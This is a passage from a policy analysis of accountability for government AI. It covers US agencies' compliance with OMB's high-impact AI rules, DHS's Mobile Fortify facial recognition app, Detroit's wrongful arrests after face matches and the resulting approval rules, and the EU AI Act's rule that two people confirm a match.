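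OMB sets no minimum rank for the "lowest appropriate level", and does not require a more senior signature for a system that can lead to detention than for one that sorts job applications. A middle manager may find it hard to refuse a system that the department's leaders have already announced, and would then sign for a risk that others had chosen. That manager, rather than the system's operator, could become Elish's moral crumple zone. Agencies could avoid this by keeping the programme head's signature and adding Canada's rule that higher-stakes systems need a more senior approver.

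### The deadline of April 3, 2026

Agencies had a year to apply the seven practices or stop using the high-impact systems that fell short. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies around the deadline and checked their inventories. The responses included:

| Agency | What it reported or did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
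| Labor | Reported that it had met every requirement, and listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information about an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
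| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not respond |

Veterans Affairs had by far the most to do, and its result suggests that a large department can complete the process. But the department wrote the entries itself. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that inventories are self-reported and inconsistent, and that some offices are unsure what to include. NASA's contradictory record shows why someone needs to check a spokesperson's assurance against the documents.

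The Energy Department's new labels may be correct, since a general office assistant doesn't necessarily make important decisions. But relabelling is still the easiest way to meet such a deadline, because the agency no longer has to comply and can leave the system unchanged. Homeland Security, whose inventory includes face recognition for immigration enforcement, had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because officials had known about the deadline in advance.

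Waivers have been rare. In 2025, FedScoop found about 20 agency compliance plans, and none reported an approved waiver. After the 2026 deadline, it identified one at the Department of Energy, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review, although the department had labelled the tool not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. Compared with this one known waiver, agencies made 110 decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact was not. This suggests that they exempt uses from the safeguards mainly by classifying them as not high-impact. That is unsurprising, since a waiver requires the Chief AI Officer's personal decision, a prompt report to OMB and a new certificate every year.

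### Human oversight after staff cuts

Both the fifth practice and OPM's reading of "principal basis" depend on staff having time to review AI output. On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back to staff.

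Rojas was discussing agents in IT and network security, not proposing that they decide benefits. He wanted them to have minimal privileges and to run on their own only on well-protected networks that the department monitored continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported human oversight. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, after which "you are still responsible for the consequences".

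Even so, the remark points to a weakness in a classification that rests on human review. An agency could truthfully record that an official examines every file, classify the system as not high-impact, and then lose half of those officials to budget cuts. The same software's output would then have more influence on each decision. OPM's template tells agencies to reconsider the classification after a material change in the workflow, and a large cut in reviewers should count as one.

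### What outsiders can compel

A person harmed by a system cannot use M-25-21 to force an agency to comply, since OMB states that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone who loses a benefit can still appeal under the benefit's own rules or sue under other laws, but not on the ground that the agency skipped the memo's impact assessment. Without the 2024 duty to notify people, that person may never learn that AI was involved. OMB can demand an agency's records on the seven practices, but the memo sets no penalty for an agency that ignores the deadline.

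Inspectors general are better placed to find out what happened. Each audits and investigates a particular agency and reports to its head and to Congress. The Inspector General Act gives them broad access to the agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from others, including suppliers of AI systems. Most cannot compel testimony from people outside the government, such as a supplier's engineers or a retired official. They also cannot take over a programme, so they can recommend that an agency suspend a model but cannot order it to. Their independence is limited too, because the president can remove most inspectors general at large agencies. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

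The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is outside the executive branch. It has a legal right to agency records and can sue an agency that withholds them. For some records, however, the president or the director of OMB can block the lawsuit by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. This means the director can sometimes keep evidence about OMB's own AI rules from GAO. An agency does not have to accept GAO's recommendations, but it must tell Congress in writing what it has done about them. Congress can then question officials, change the law or withhold money.

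GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is typical of such audits. Between October 2024 and April 2026, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. It found that none of the four systematically collected lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms secured the right to test a supplier's system. GAO recommended that each agency require its staff to do so, and all four agreed. During the audit, OMB replaced the rules on both using and buying AI.

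## Facial recognition in US immigration enforcement

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted no updated inventory by the April 2026 deadline. By then, its agents had been using Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition phone app, on the street for more than ten months. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that arrests and deports people inside the country, uses the app to identify people. Another part of DHS, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), built the app and runs the matching, with technology from the Japanese company NEC.

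### How the app works

The public knows the app's workings mainly from an internal privacy document, which reporters obtained through a records request for 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* draws on the same document to describe the steps:

1. An agent photographs a person's face. ICE gives people no chance to decline.
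2. The app sends the photograph to CBP, which compares it with images the government already holds.
3. If CBP's system finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints for a second search.
4. The app displays any possible match, with details such as a name, date of birth and possible citizenship status.
5. CBP keeps the photograph for 15 years, even if it matched nobody and even if the person is a US citizen.

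Matching software measures how similar two faces are, so it can confuse people who look alike, and the risk grows with the number of faces it searches. If hypothetical software mistook two strangers for each other once in 100 million comparisons, comparing a traveller with her own passport photograph would almost never produce a false match. The databases behind Mobile Fortify hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). At that error rate, searching all of them for one unknown face would produce about 12 false matches. A real search may cover fewer images and display only the closest match, but that match can still be the wrong person.

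### A lead or an identification

An agent can treat a possible match as a lead to investigate further, for instance by examining documents, or as an identification that settles who the person is. A 2023 DHS directive barred officials from using a match as the "sole basis" for enforcement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other advocacy groups quoted this rule in a letter to the department's chief privacy officer (EPIC, 2025). DHS had already withdrawn the directive in February 2025, according to the *Complaint* in EPIC's lawsuit against the department (EPIC, 2026).

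ICE has since given matches more weight. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* records that ICE told its deportation officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know. ICE also calls the result a "definitive" determination of immigration status, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts*. EPIC's letter adds that agents can apparently rely on a match even when other evidence contradicts it. CBP is more cautious at the border, where its officers check identity documents if there is a problem with a match.

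In the Mobile Fortify entry in DHS's AI inventory, ICE describes no supervisor or second examiner who must confirm a match before an agent detains someone. In effect, the agent using the app signs off on the match alone.

Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* uses court records to describe a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, in late 2025. Agents followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. An officer photographed a woman, whom the court calls M-J-M-A-, and the facial recognition app returned a "similar person". The officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned someone else, and the agents arrested the woman anyway. The judge noted that only fingerprinting would have made the officers certain. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests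 a day, which gave the team a reason not to spend long on doubtful matches.

### One vendor and two agencies

ICE says in the inventory entry that it "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" behind the app. CBP owns and operates the models, ICE has no contract with NEC, and the app only displays CBP's results. The table shows who could have known about a problem and who could have stopped the app.

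| Body | Part in the system | What it is placed to know | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | Supplies the matching technology to CBP | How its software performs in general | Only its own supply |
| CBP | Runs the models and stores the images | How well the models match faces against its records | ICE's access to the models |
| ICE | Photographs people and acts on the results | Conditions on the street, and which arrests were mistakes | Its own agents' use of the app |
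| DHS headquarters | Sets the rules and publishes the inventory | What the two agencies report | Use by either agency |

There are good reasons to share a system. DHS says agents in the field had to search several databases with little information, and that the app speeds up identification and helps investigate cases and protect victims. Separate models at ICE would also have needed their own maintenance and testing.

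Facial recognition that works at an airport may not work as well on a street. Markey (2025) and eight other senators raised this in a letter to ICE, citing a federal test in which the technology was less accurate with blurred or badly lit images and with faces seen from the side. They asked whether ICE had tested the app it uses on poor images and whether it counted wrong identifications. They requested answers by October 2, 2025, and a month later ICE had not replied. ICE takes the photographs and makes the arrests but does not evaluate the models, which CBP runs. To measure how often the app leads ICE to the wrong person, someone has to combine CBP's match records with the outcomes of ICE's arrests.

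Local police may also be involved in these decisions. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, CBP launched an app, Mobile Identify, for police who help with immigration enforcement. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go, so the officer who made the stop may have no match to examine.

### The privacy assessment

Before a DHS agency starts using a system that collects personal data, its privacy staff complete a short screening document called a privacy threshold analysis. It determines whether the system needs a full privacy impact assessment, a detailed study of the data and the risks. The privacy officers of CBP and ICE found that Mobile Fortify was "privacy sensitive" and needed both an assessment and a public notice describing the records it would create. But they also decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient",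 so ICE published no separate assessment of the app.

The existing document was a 2019 assessment of ICE's enforcement database. Reusing it would make sense if Mobile Fortify handled the same data about the same people. As EPIC's letter points out, the 2019 assessment covered people whom ICE was already investigating or trying to deport. Agents can use Mobile Fortify on anyone they meet, including citizens, so the assessment could not have examined the risks of scanning strangers.

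Biometric Update reports that the officers finished their analysis in February 2025, while EPIC gives the date as May 12. Either way, they had identified the need for a new assessment before ICE began using the app on May 20. Nobody had to sign a waiver, because an older assessment nominally covered the app.

Eight months later, in the inventory that DHS published on January 28, 2026, ICE still marked these items as "in progress":

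- testing before deployment
- the AI impact assessment, which would identify the app's possible effects on people
- the independent review
- monitoring and operator training
- a fail-safe and an appeal process

ICE was not yet breaking M-25-21, which gave agencies until April 3 to comply. But testing "before deployment" cannot protect people from a system already in use, and by early February agents had used the app about 100,000 times, according to a *WIRED* report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The app had its authorisation to operate, according to the entry, but that approval mainly concerns IT security, and the study of the app's effects on people was unfinished.

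### The July 2026 inventory

DHS updated its inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. By then it had filled in most of the missing safeguards for its more than 50 high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Agencies had to stop using non-compliant high-impact systems in April. Quinn Anex-Ries, who had also criticised the health department's relabelling, asked what had been happening to DHS's systems between April and July. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

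The department also changed how it classified several systems:

| System | Change | Explanation from DHS |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity tool for travellers | High-impact to not high-impact, with its safeguard entries deleted | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database, which includes facial recognition for visa checks | High-impact to not high-impact | It works as an advanced search and is not a principal basis for decisions |
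| Answer Engine, an airport screening tool | Raised to high-impact | None, but DHS described its safeguards |
| ICE's licence-plate reader | Deployed to pilot, with its safeguard entries deleted | None |
| ICE's "Hurricane Score" | Retired | None reported |

A written reason lets outsiders challenge a downgrade, as they can with the visa database. They have less information about CBP's traveller tool than before. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, where Anex-Ries also works, called it possibly the "most troubling entry", because CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence.

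The licence-plate reader shows how the exemption for pilots can help an agency that has missed a deadline. The tool had been in use since September 2025, and its safeguards were all still "in progress" in January. Once ICE called the tool a pilot, the seven practices were no longer compulsory, provided the pilot met the exemption's conditions. ICE may have reduced its use of the tool, but it did not explain why it changed the label.

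The Hurricane Score rated, from one to five, the risk that people ICE monitored outside detention would try to disappear. ICE had used the scores since February 2019. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the tool had not helped as ICE intended. Retiring the tool protects people from future errors, but it counts as accountability in Bovens's sense only if ICE explains how accurate the scores were and what happened to people who received high ones.

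### Whether human review makes a tool low-impact

Mobile Fortify is on the high-impact list. Many other tools are not, because DHS argues that they only support a human decision. DHS's January inventory had 205 active AI uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. DHS labelled 51 of them high-impact, and first presumed that another 46 were high-impact but then decided they were not. If the government-wide figures were counted the same way, DHS made about two-fifths of the 110 such reversals across all agencies.

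One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information from records such as warrants. DHS says ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for any decision. Another tool outside the high-impact list runs the surveillance towers on the border, which alert agents when a camera detects a person. DHS argues that this AI "merely alerts" agents, who then decide what to do.

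Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that people cannot judge an output independently once they have seen it. Froude works at Democracy Forward, a legal group that represents the plaintiffs in EPIC's lawsuit. By itself, this argument is too broad, since any information influences the person who reads it, and almost every tool would count as high-impact. Her point about the towers is stronger. Agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the software determines where they go and which movements nobody investigates. Agents can correct a false alarm when they arrive, but when the software misses a movement, nobody is sent who could catch the error.

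In the Oregon case, an officer described the ELITE app as a map of people with an "immigration nexus", which could simply mean they had once dealt with the immigration authorities. According to testimony, its leads were generally "not accurate". DHS may still be right about the AI itself, if the AI only tidies up addresses and other software draws the map. But agents used the map to help choose where to look for people to arrest. Canada's test covers systems that contribute to a decision at any stage, so it would probably cover the app. Under the US test, an agency can consider each component separately and find that none is a principal basis for the arrest.

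### Errors and lawsuits

Few errors by Mobile Fortify have been publicly confirmed. Tech Policy Press cites a 404 Media report that the app misidentified a woman twice during a raid. This appears to be the Oregon case. The senators' letter describes a citizen whom ICE held in a county jail for 30 hours in April 2025 after a false "biometric confirmation". That was a month before ICE says it began using Mobile Fortify, so the error probably came from another system. These cases cannot show how often the app is wrong, and people who are scanned but never arrested may not learn of a false match.

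The Oregon lawsuit has gone furthest in court. In February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered immigration agents in the state to stop making arrests without a warrant unless the person was likely to escape before they could get one, according to OPB's *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon* (2026). The government argued that a January memo from ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, had already solved the problem by telling agents to assess and document that likelihood for every such arrest. The judge suggested that the memo did not match what agents had been doing. The government appealed in April, according to Yoder's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* (2026), and the case was still active in November. The order does not restrict agents' use of the app.

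Other lawsuits concern how agencies store and use the data. Illinois is challenging the 15-year storage of citizens' photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. EPIC and three people who had observed immigration agents sued in July, alleging that DHS photographed observers, kept records on them and used the records to cancel their membership of programmes that speed travellers through airport checks. Kimery (2026) reported in October, in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, that court records from a similar case in Maine show how ICE's files can feed into CBP's border screening. An ICE agent's record of an encounter could therefore affect how CBP treats the person later.

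Judges can compel evidence that senators could only request, but they cannot always get it quickly. In a California case about arrest tactics, a judge ordered the government to copy the data on phones agents had used in their operations. When the government did not comply, the judge held it in contempt and fined it $500 a day, according to Law360's *Fed. Gov't Held In Contempt By Judge Over ICE Phone Data*. At that rate, a year's delay would cost $182,500, which is a small sum for a federal department.

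### The remaining watchdogs

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created after the September 11 attacks, would normally examine a programme like this. Biometric Update describes it as "virtually incapacitated" during President Trump's second term, with few members left. The department's inspector general is still operating, and warned in early 2025 that DHS needed better governance of its AI, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The inspector general has since criticised ICE's technology in an audit of tools for drug investigations, which was covered in August 2026 in *‘Atrocious’ tech hurt ICE investigation branch efforts to counter fentanyl influx* (Wilkinson, 2026).

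*GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GAO, Congress's auditor, found in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. In that inventory, ICE had marked Mobile Fortify's safeguards "in progress". An agency can fill in every field without completing the safeguards, so GAO's finding does not show whether the app was safe to use.

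A new DHS AI directive took effect in September 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now only has to ensure that it "complies" with them. The Chief AI Officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. ICE told FedScoop that its use of AI is subject to rules on governance, documentation and reporting, and that it would check a new monitoring contract against the directive.

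A waiver must be consistent with the law and with government-wide policy, so the Chief AI Officer still has to follow M-25-21's procedure to waive any of the seven practices. The new power matters most for rules that DHS made for itself. Bowman says the officer can waive one of those without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without notifying Congress or the public, and that the waiver has no expiry date.

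## Detroit: who must approve an arrest after a face match

A Detroit detective needs the agreement of five other people in the police department to make an arrest based on a face match, whereas an ICE agent can act alone on a match from Mobile Fortify. In Detroit, two examiners and a supervisor must confirm the match, and two commanders must approve the arrest. The city built up these rules after false matches led its police to arrest three Black residents of the area: Michael Oliver in 2019, Robert Williams in 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023.

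### From a blurred picture to a warrant

On October 2, 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The fullest account of the investigation is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan filed for Williams. It presents one side's case, but it quotes police officials admitting several of the main errors at a public meeting in July 2020.

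The police did nothing for five months. In March 2019, a detective took a still from the store's security video, in which the man's face was blurred, badly lit and partly hidden by his cap. He sent it to an analyst in the department's Crime Intelligence Unit, who forwarded it to the Michigan State Police. Their search matched it to an expired driving licence photograph of Williams, but not to his current one. The state police warned in capital letters in their report that the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. They left out the software's confidence score and the other possible matches, and nobody in Detroit asked for them.

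Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case in May, put Williams's photograph in a line-up with five others. A salesperson had talked to the thief in person for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to force its staff to appear in court, so Bussa showed the line-up to a security contractor who had not been in the store and had only watched the video. Another detective had told her that facial recognition had already produced a match. Bussa stood nearby while she compared the six photographs with a still from the video and chose Williams.

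Bussa wrote his warrant request that day. He reported that facial recognition had returned a "hit" and that the contractor had picked Williams, but he left out that she had never seen the thief. None of his supervisors was in the office, so he got a signature from a sergeant who worked in timekeeping and had no experience of investigations. In August, a prosecutor authorised the request and a magistrate issued the warrant, though neither had received the video.

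Nobody recorded what these people were thinking, but the material each of them had suggests what they took for granted:

| Person | What they probably took as established | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| State police examiner | Detroit had sent a usable picture | Detroit had no rule on picture quality |
| Bussa | The search had found a likely suspect | A lead from a partly hidden face |
| Security contractor | The police had already matched the thief | The same lead |
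| Sergeant | The detective had enough evidence | Bussa had no training as a detective |
| Prosecutor | A witness had identified Williams, and a supervisor had checked the case | The "witness" had seen only the video, and the supervisor had never investigated a crime |
| Magistrate | The prosecutor had examined the evidence | The prosecutor had not received the video |

On January 9, 2020, officers handcuffed Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. The next day, he held the still up beside his face, and the investigators questioning him realised he was not the thief. They told him they had no authority to release him. He spent about eight more hours in a cell, for a total of about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest.

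### Why three approvals did not help

The sergeant, the prosecutor and the magistrate all judged the same written request. A warrant requires probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. Bussa appeared to have two pieces of evidence, a computer match and a witness's choice. But both came from the same video, so the witness, a contractor, had only repeated the software's comparison by eye. An approver who reads a summary can notice a weak argument but can't tell that the summary leaves something out.

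A line-up adds less evidence to a face match than it seems to, even when the witness saw the crime. Facial recognition finds people who look like the culprit, so the person it finds will probably resemble the culprit more than the other faces in the line-up do, as the ACLU of Minnesota points out. Suppose one search in ten returns an innocent person, and a witness with a poor memory picks one of six photographs at random. If the two errors were independent, both would happen in one case out of 60. But if the innocent person looks so much like the culprit that the witness picks him half the time, both would happen in one case out of 20.

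Woodruff's case had a real eyewitness, the victim of a carjacking in January 2023. Detectives showed the victim a line-up that included the same image of Woodruff that the software had matched, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The police chief compared this to putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup". Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the witnesses had not described a pregnant carjacker, but the detective did not go back to ask them. Police held her for 11 hours. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the prosecutor later dropped the charges because the victim did not come to court, so the false match was not the formal reason.

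By then, Detroit's rules required two examiners and a supervisor to confirm each match. These reviewers check whether two faces look alike, so an innocent person who closely resembles the suspect can pass no matter how many people repeat the check. Telling the two people apart will probably take other evidence, such as a phone record or an alibi.

Bussa also investigated Oliver's case, in which evidence of that kind existed. The victim's video showed a man with no tattoos on his arms, while Oliver's arms were covered in them. According to the complaint, Bussa did not mention this in his warrant request, and Oliver spent three days in custody.

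After Woodruff sued, the police chief blamed poor police work, not the technology, BridgeDetroit reported. His predecessor, James Craig, had called the Williams investigation "sloppy, sloppy". Neither detective is a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone, because both could have looked for more evidence and Bussa chose what to tell the magistrate. But Bussa's managers were also at fault if, as the complaint alleges, the department gave new detectives no formal training between at least 2017 and 2020, and colleagues did not correct Bussa when they saw him run a line-up with someone who was not an eyewitness.

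### The Board's rules of 2019

Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners is a civilian body that oversees the police. Voters created it through a city charter that took effect in 1974, according to its *2024 Charter-Mandated Annual Report* (2025). It functions as a governance board for facial recognition but sits outside the police hierarchy, and the department needs its approval for any change to the facial recognition policy.

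The department bought its software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. The Board approved one in September 2019, although the ACLU had asked it to reject the technology, as Security Magazine reported. The policy limits searches to violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, which roughly means breaking into a home while armed or while someone is inside. Police may not use facial recognition on live video or mobile devices. Misuse can lead to dismissal, and the department must send the Board weekly figures on its searches.

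The magistrate had issued Williams's warrant the month before. The new policy banned searches for thefts like this one, but it did not require anyone to review old cases, so officers arrested him on the warrant four months later. In July 2020, Craig told the Board that the policy would have prevented the arrest. He was probably right about a shoplifting case, but the policy did not prevent Woodruff's arrest for a violent crime.

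The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2024), a presentation to the Board, describes how the department now reviews a match:

1. An analyst in the Crime Intelligence Unit checks that the detective's request meets the policy.
2. The analyst searches a statewide database of police mugshots and compares the faces it returns.
3. If the analyst finds a possible match, a second analyst reviews it.
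4. If the second analyst agrees, a supervisor reviews it too.
5. The analyst sends the detective a report that describes the match as a lead.

Having two people examine a match resembles the European Union's two-person rule. A commissioner asked in 2025 how long the examiners train to compare faces and was told three days, according to meeting notes by Ziyad (2025), in *Board of Police Commissioners*.

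In August 2023, after the Woodruff lawsuit, the department added two commanders to the approval process, one from the detective's own unit and one from Investigative Operations. Both must approve in writing before an arrest or a warrant request.

### What a detective now needs for a warrant

Williams settled his lawsuit in June 2024. The city agreed to pay him $300,000, as reported by White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, but did not admit liability. The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), commits the police to a revised policy with these conditions for an arrest or a warrant request:

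- Detectives must establish probable cause "using legally authorized methods other than Facial Recognition".
- A request "shall not be made solely on the basis of an investigative lead" from facial recognition "in combination with a lineup identification".
- It "must be supported by additional independent reliable evidence".
- The detective needs "written approval from their commanding officer and the commanding officer of Investigative Operations".

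The second condition describes what happened to Williams. The settlement also changed how detectives run photo line-ups. Before the line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence besides the match points to the suspect. Only a witness who saw the culprit in person may view the photographs, and no photograph may come from the facial recognition search. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness that the police used facial recognition.

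Detectives must attach the report on the match to any warrant request. The report includes the original picture, any changes the police made to it and any features that make the match less reliable, such as poor light. A prosecutor or magistrate can therefore see how much of the face the picture showed. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) adds that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used facial recognition as evidence, which alerts someone with a reason to challenge it.

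The commanders' part of the form has boxes for evidence that supports the arrest, including DNA, fingerprints, phone records and witness statements, but none for evidence against the arrest. A detective could leave out something like Oliver's tattoos and still give both commanders a complete form. A question about contrary evidence would make that omission harder to excuse.

### Fewer searches and an unpublished audit

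| Year | Searches | Possible matches or leads |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | About 69 |
| 2021 | 136 | No figure |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025 (to December 28) | 9 | 1 |

The 2020 figures come from BridgeDetroit, and the 2021 peak from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The later figures come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) and *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). All nine people whose pictures the police searched in 2025 were Black men. When a commissioner asked about similar proportions in earlier years, the department replied that most of the city's residents are African American.

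The department told BridgeDetroit that the stricter rules it introduced in August 2024 had led to the decline. Those rules cannot explain all of it, because they applied for less than half of 2024, and searches that year were already down by about three-quarters. Detectives have needed the commanders' approval since August 2023, and that requirement may have discouraged searches earlier.

Nobody outside the department can tell how many arrests followed face-match leads. The weekly reports give only the number of searches and leads, and the department says it has no figures on arrests or convictions. But two commanders must sign a form before every arrest or warrant request that follows a lead, so the department could count those forms.

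The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists no policy violations in 2025 or between January 1 and February 15, 2026. The department made these findings about its own staff. BridgeDetroit sought a separate count of Detroit's searches from the state police, who quoted a price of $1,000 for the records. Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest* reports that a woman sued in 2025 over what she says was another wrongful arrest after a face match, but that the police deny using facial recognition in her case.

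The settlement required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. In each case, auditors from the department's own Civil Rights Division had to look for independent evidence against the suspect, and the department had to notify the prosecutor if there was none. The 180-day deadline passed in December 2024. In April 2026, a spokesperson confirmed to BridgeDetroit that the audit was finished but could not immediately provide a summary. The public therefore does not know how many other people Detroit arrested on evidence as weak as that against Williams, or whether prosecutors reopened any of their cases.

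### The case for keeping the software

The police department told BridgeDetroit that facial recognition "has its challenges" but is a useful tool for identifying suspects in serious crimes. The state police argue that without it, examiners would have to compare images by hand, which would make investigations slower and more expensive and put the public at greater risk. A lead can help when detectives have a picture and no name. But Detroit has not published how many cases its searches helped solve, so nobody can compare that benefit with the three known wrongful arrests, or know what the city lost by searching less.

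### Forces that ignored similar warnings

Many police forces tell their officers that a match is only a lead. In January 2025, The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reported that officers had ignored such standards. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) quotes the investigation as saying that some appeared to "treat software suggestions as facts". Seven of the eight people the investigation identified as wrongly arrested were Black. Durden's *AI Facial Recognition Software Is Fueling A Rise In False Arrests* (2025), a second-hand summary, says the newspaper had detailed records from 23 departments and found that 15, including Detroit, had arrested people on matches without independent evidence.

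An earlier Post investigation, listed in the AI Incident Database, found that police had arrested hundreds of people after face matches and seldom disclosed that they had used the software. By June 2026 there were 15 known errors nationwide, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The true number is probably higher, because people who do not know about a match cannot challenge it.

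Detroit's rules are harder to ignore because a federal court can enforce them. Williams can ask the court to act if the city breaks the agreement, and the police department may not propose weakening the agreement's protections. The court's enforcement power and the ban on such proposals both end in June 2028. After that, the Board of Police Commissioners will decide whether to keep the rules.

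## The European Union's AI Act: two people must confirm a match

The European Union's AI Act sets a check on face matches similar to Detroit's for all member states. From December 2027, an organisation that identifies someone with facial recognition will need two people to confirm the match before acting on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

The rule is part of the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" ones, which include many uses in policing, migration and welfare. Most of these duties fall on a system's provider or on its deployer, the body that uses it. A public body that builds its own software is both.

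### What the two people must do

The rule covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement by comparing features such as their faces with a database. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the amended text, the deployer may take "no action or decision" based on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The second person must therefore examine the match, not just countersign the first person's conclusion, and must be free to reject it.

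The Act's preamble makes the rule easier to satisfy. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the two people can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person who ran the search, so two colleagues under the same manager would be enough. The software's automatic log can serve as the record of their checks, and the Act requires that log to identify them. The rule also rests on the assumption that a second person will catch errors the first one missed, which experiments would have to test.

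Not every face search is "remote". In the European Commission's example, a stadium gate that checks visitors against a list of banned fans falls outside the definition because people actively step in front of the camera. Comparing a picture from a security camera with a database of indexed online photographs falls within it. A phone app like Mobile Fortify would be hard to classify, because a person whom an officer stops and photographs knows about the camera but has hardly chosen to take part. If a court decided that such a scan was not remote, the two-person rule would not apply.

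### What the exception leaves

The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the rule "disproportionate". The exception has to be in a law, so a police chief cannot make it, and police must follow the rule if no law exempts them. But the article does not define "disproportionate" or require legislators to provide evidence or a replacement safeguard. A country could exempt only urgent searches, such as those for a kidnapped child, or every search its police make.

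If countries use the exception fully, the rule will mainly bind private companies and public bodies such as transport operators, which can refuse someone entry to a building but cannot jail or deport anyone. People facing jail or deportation would then get the least protection from the rule.

An exception is practical because a small border post may not have two trained examiners on duty at night. Detroit manages a similar check, but it now runs so few searches that its experience is weak evidence of what a busy border post could manage. Legislators could still have written a narrower exception. The Act lets police start an urgent live facial recognition search and request authorisation within 24 hours. A similar rule could have let officers act on one person's confirmation in an emergency and obtain the second soon afterwards.

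Exempt police forces must still meet the Act's general duties on human oversight. At least one trained person must be able to interpret the system's output and disregard it, and the provider must help that person stay aware of automation bias.

### Who holds which duty

The table covers a high-risk system that a public body uses. It follows the amended Act as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

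| Duty | Holder | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system for human oversight, test it, document it and write instructions | Provider | Fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
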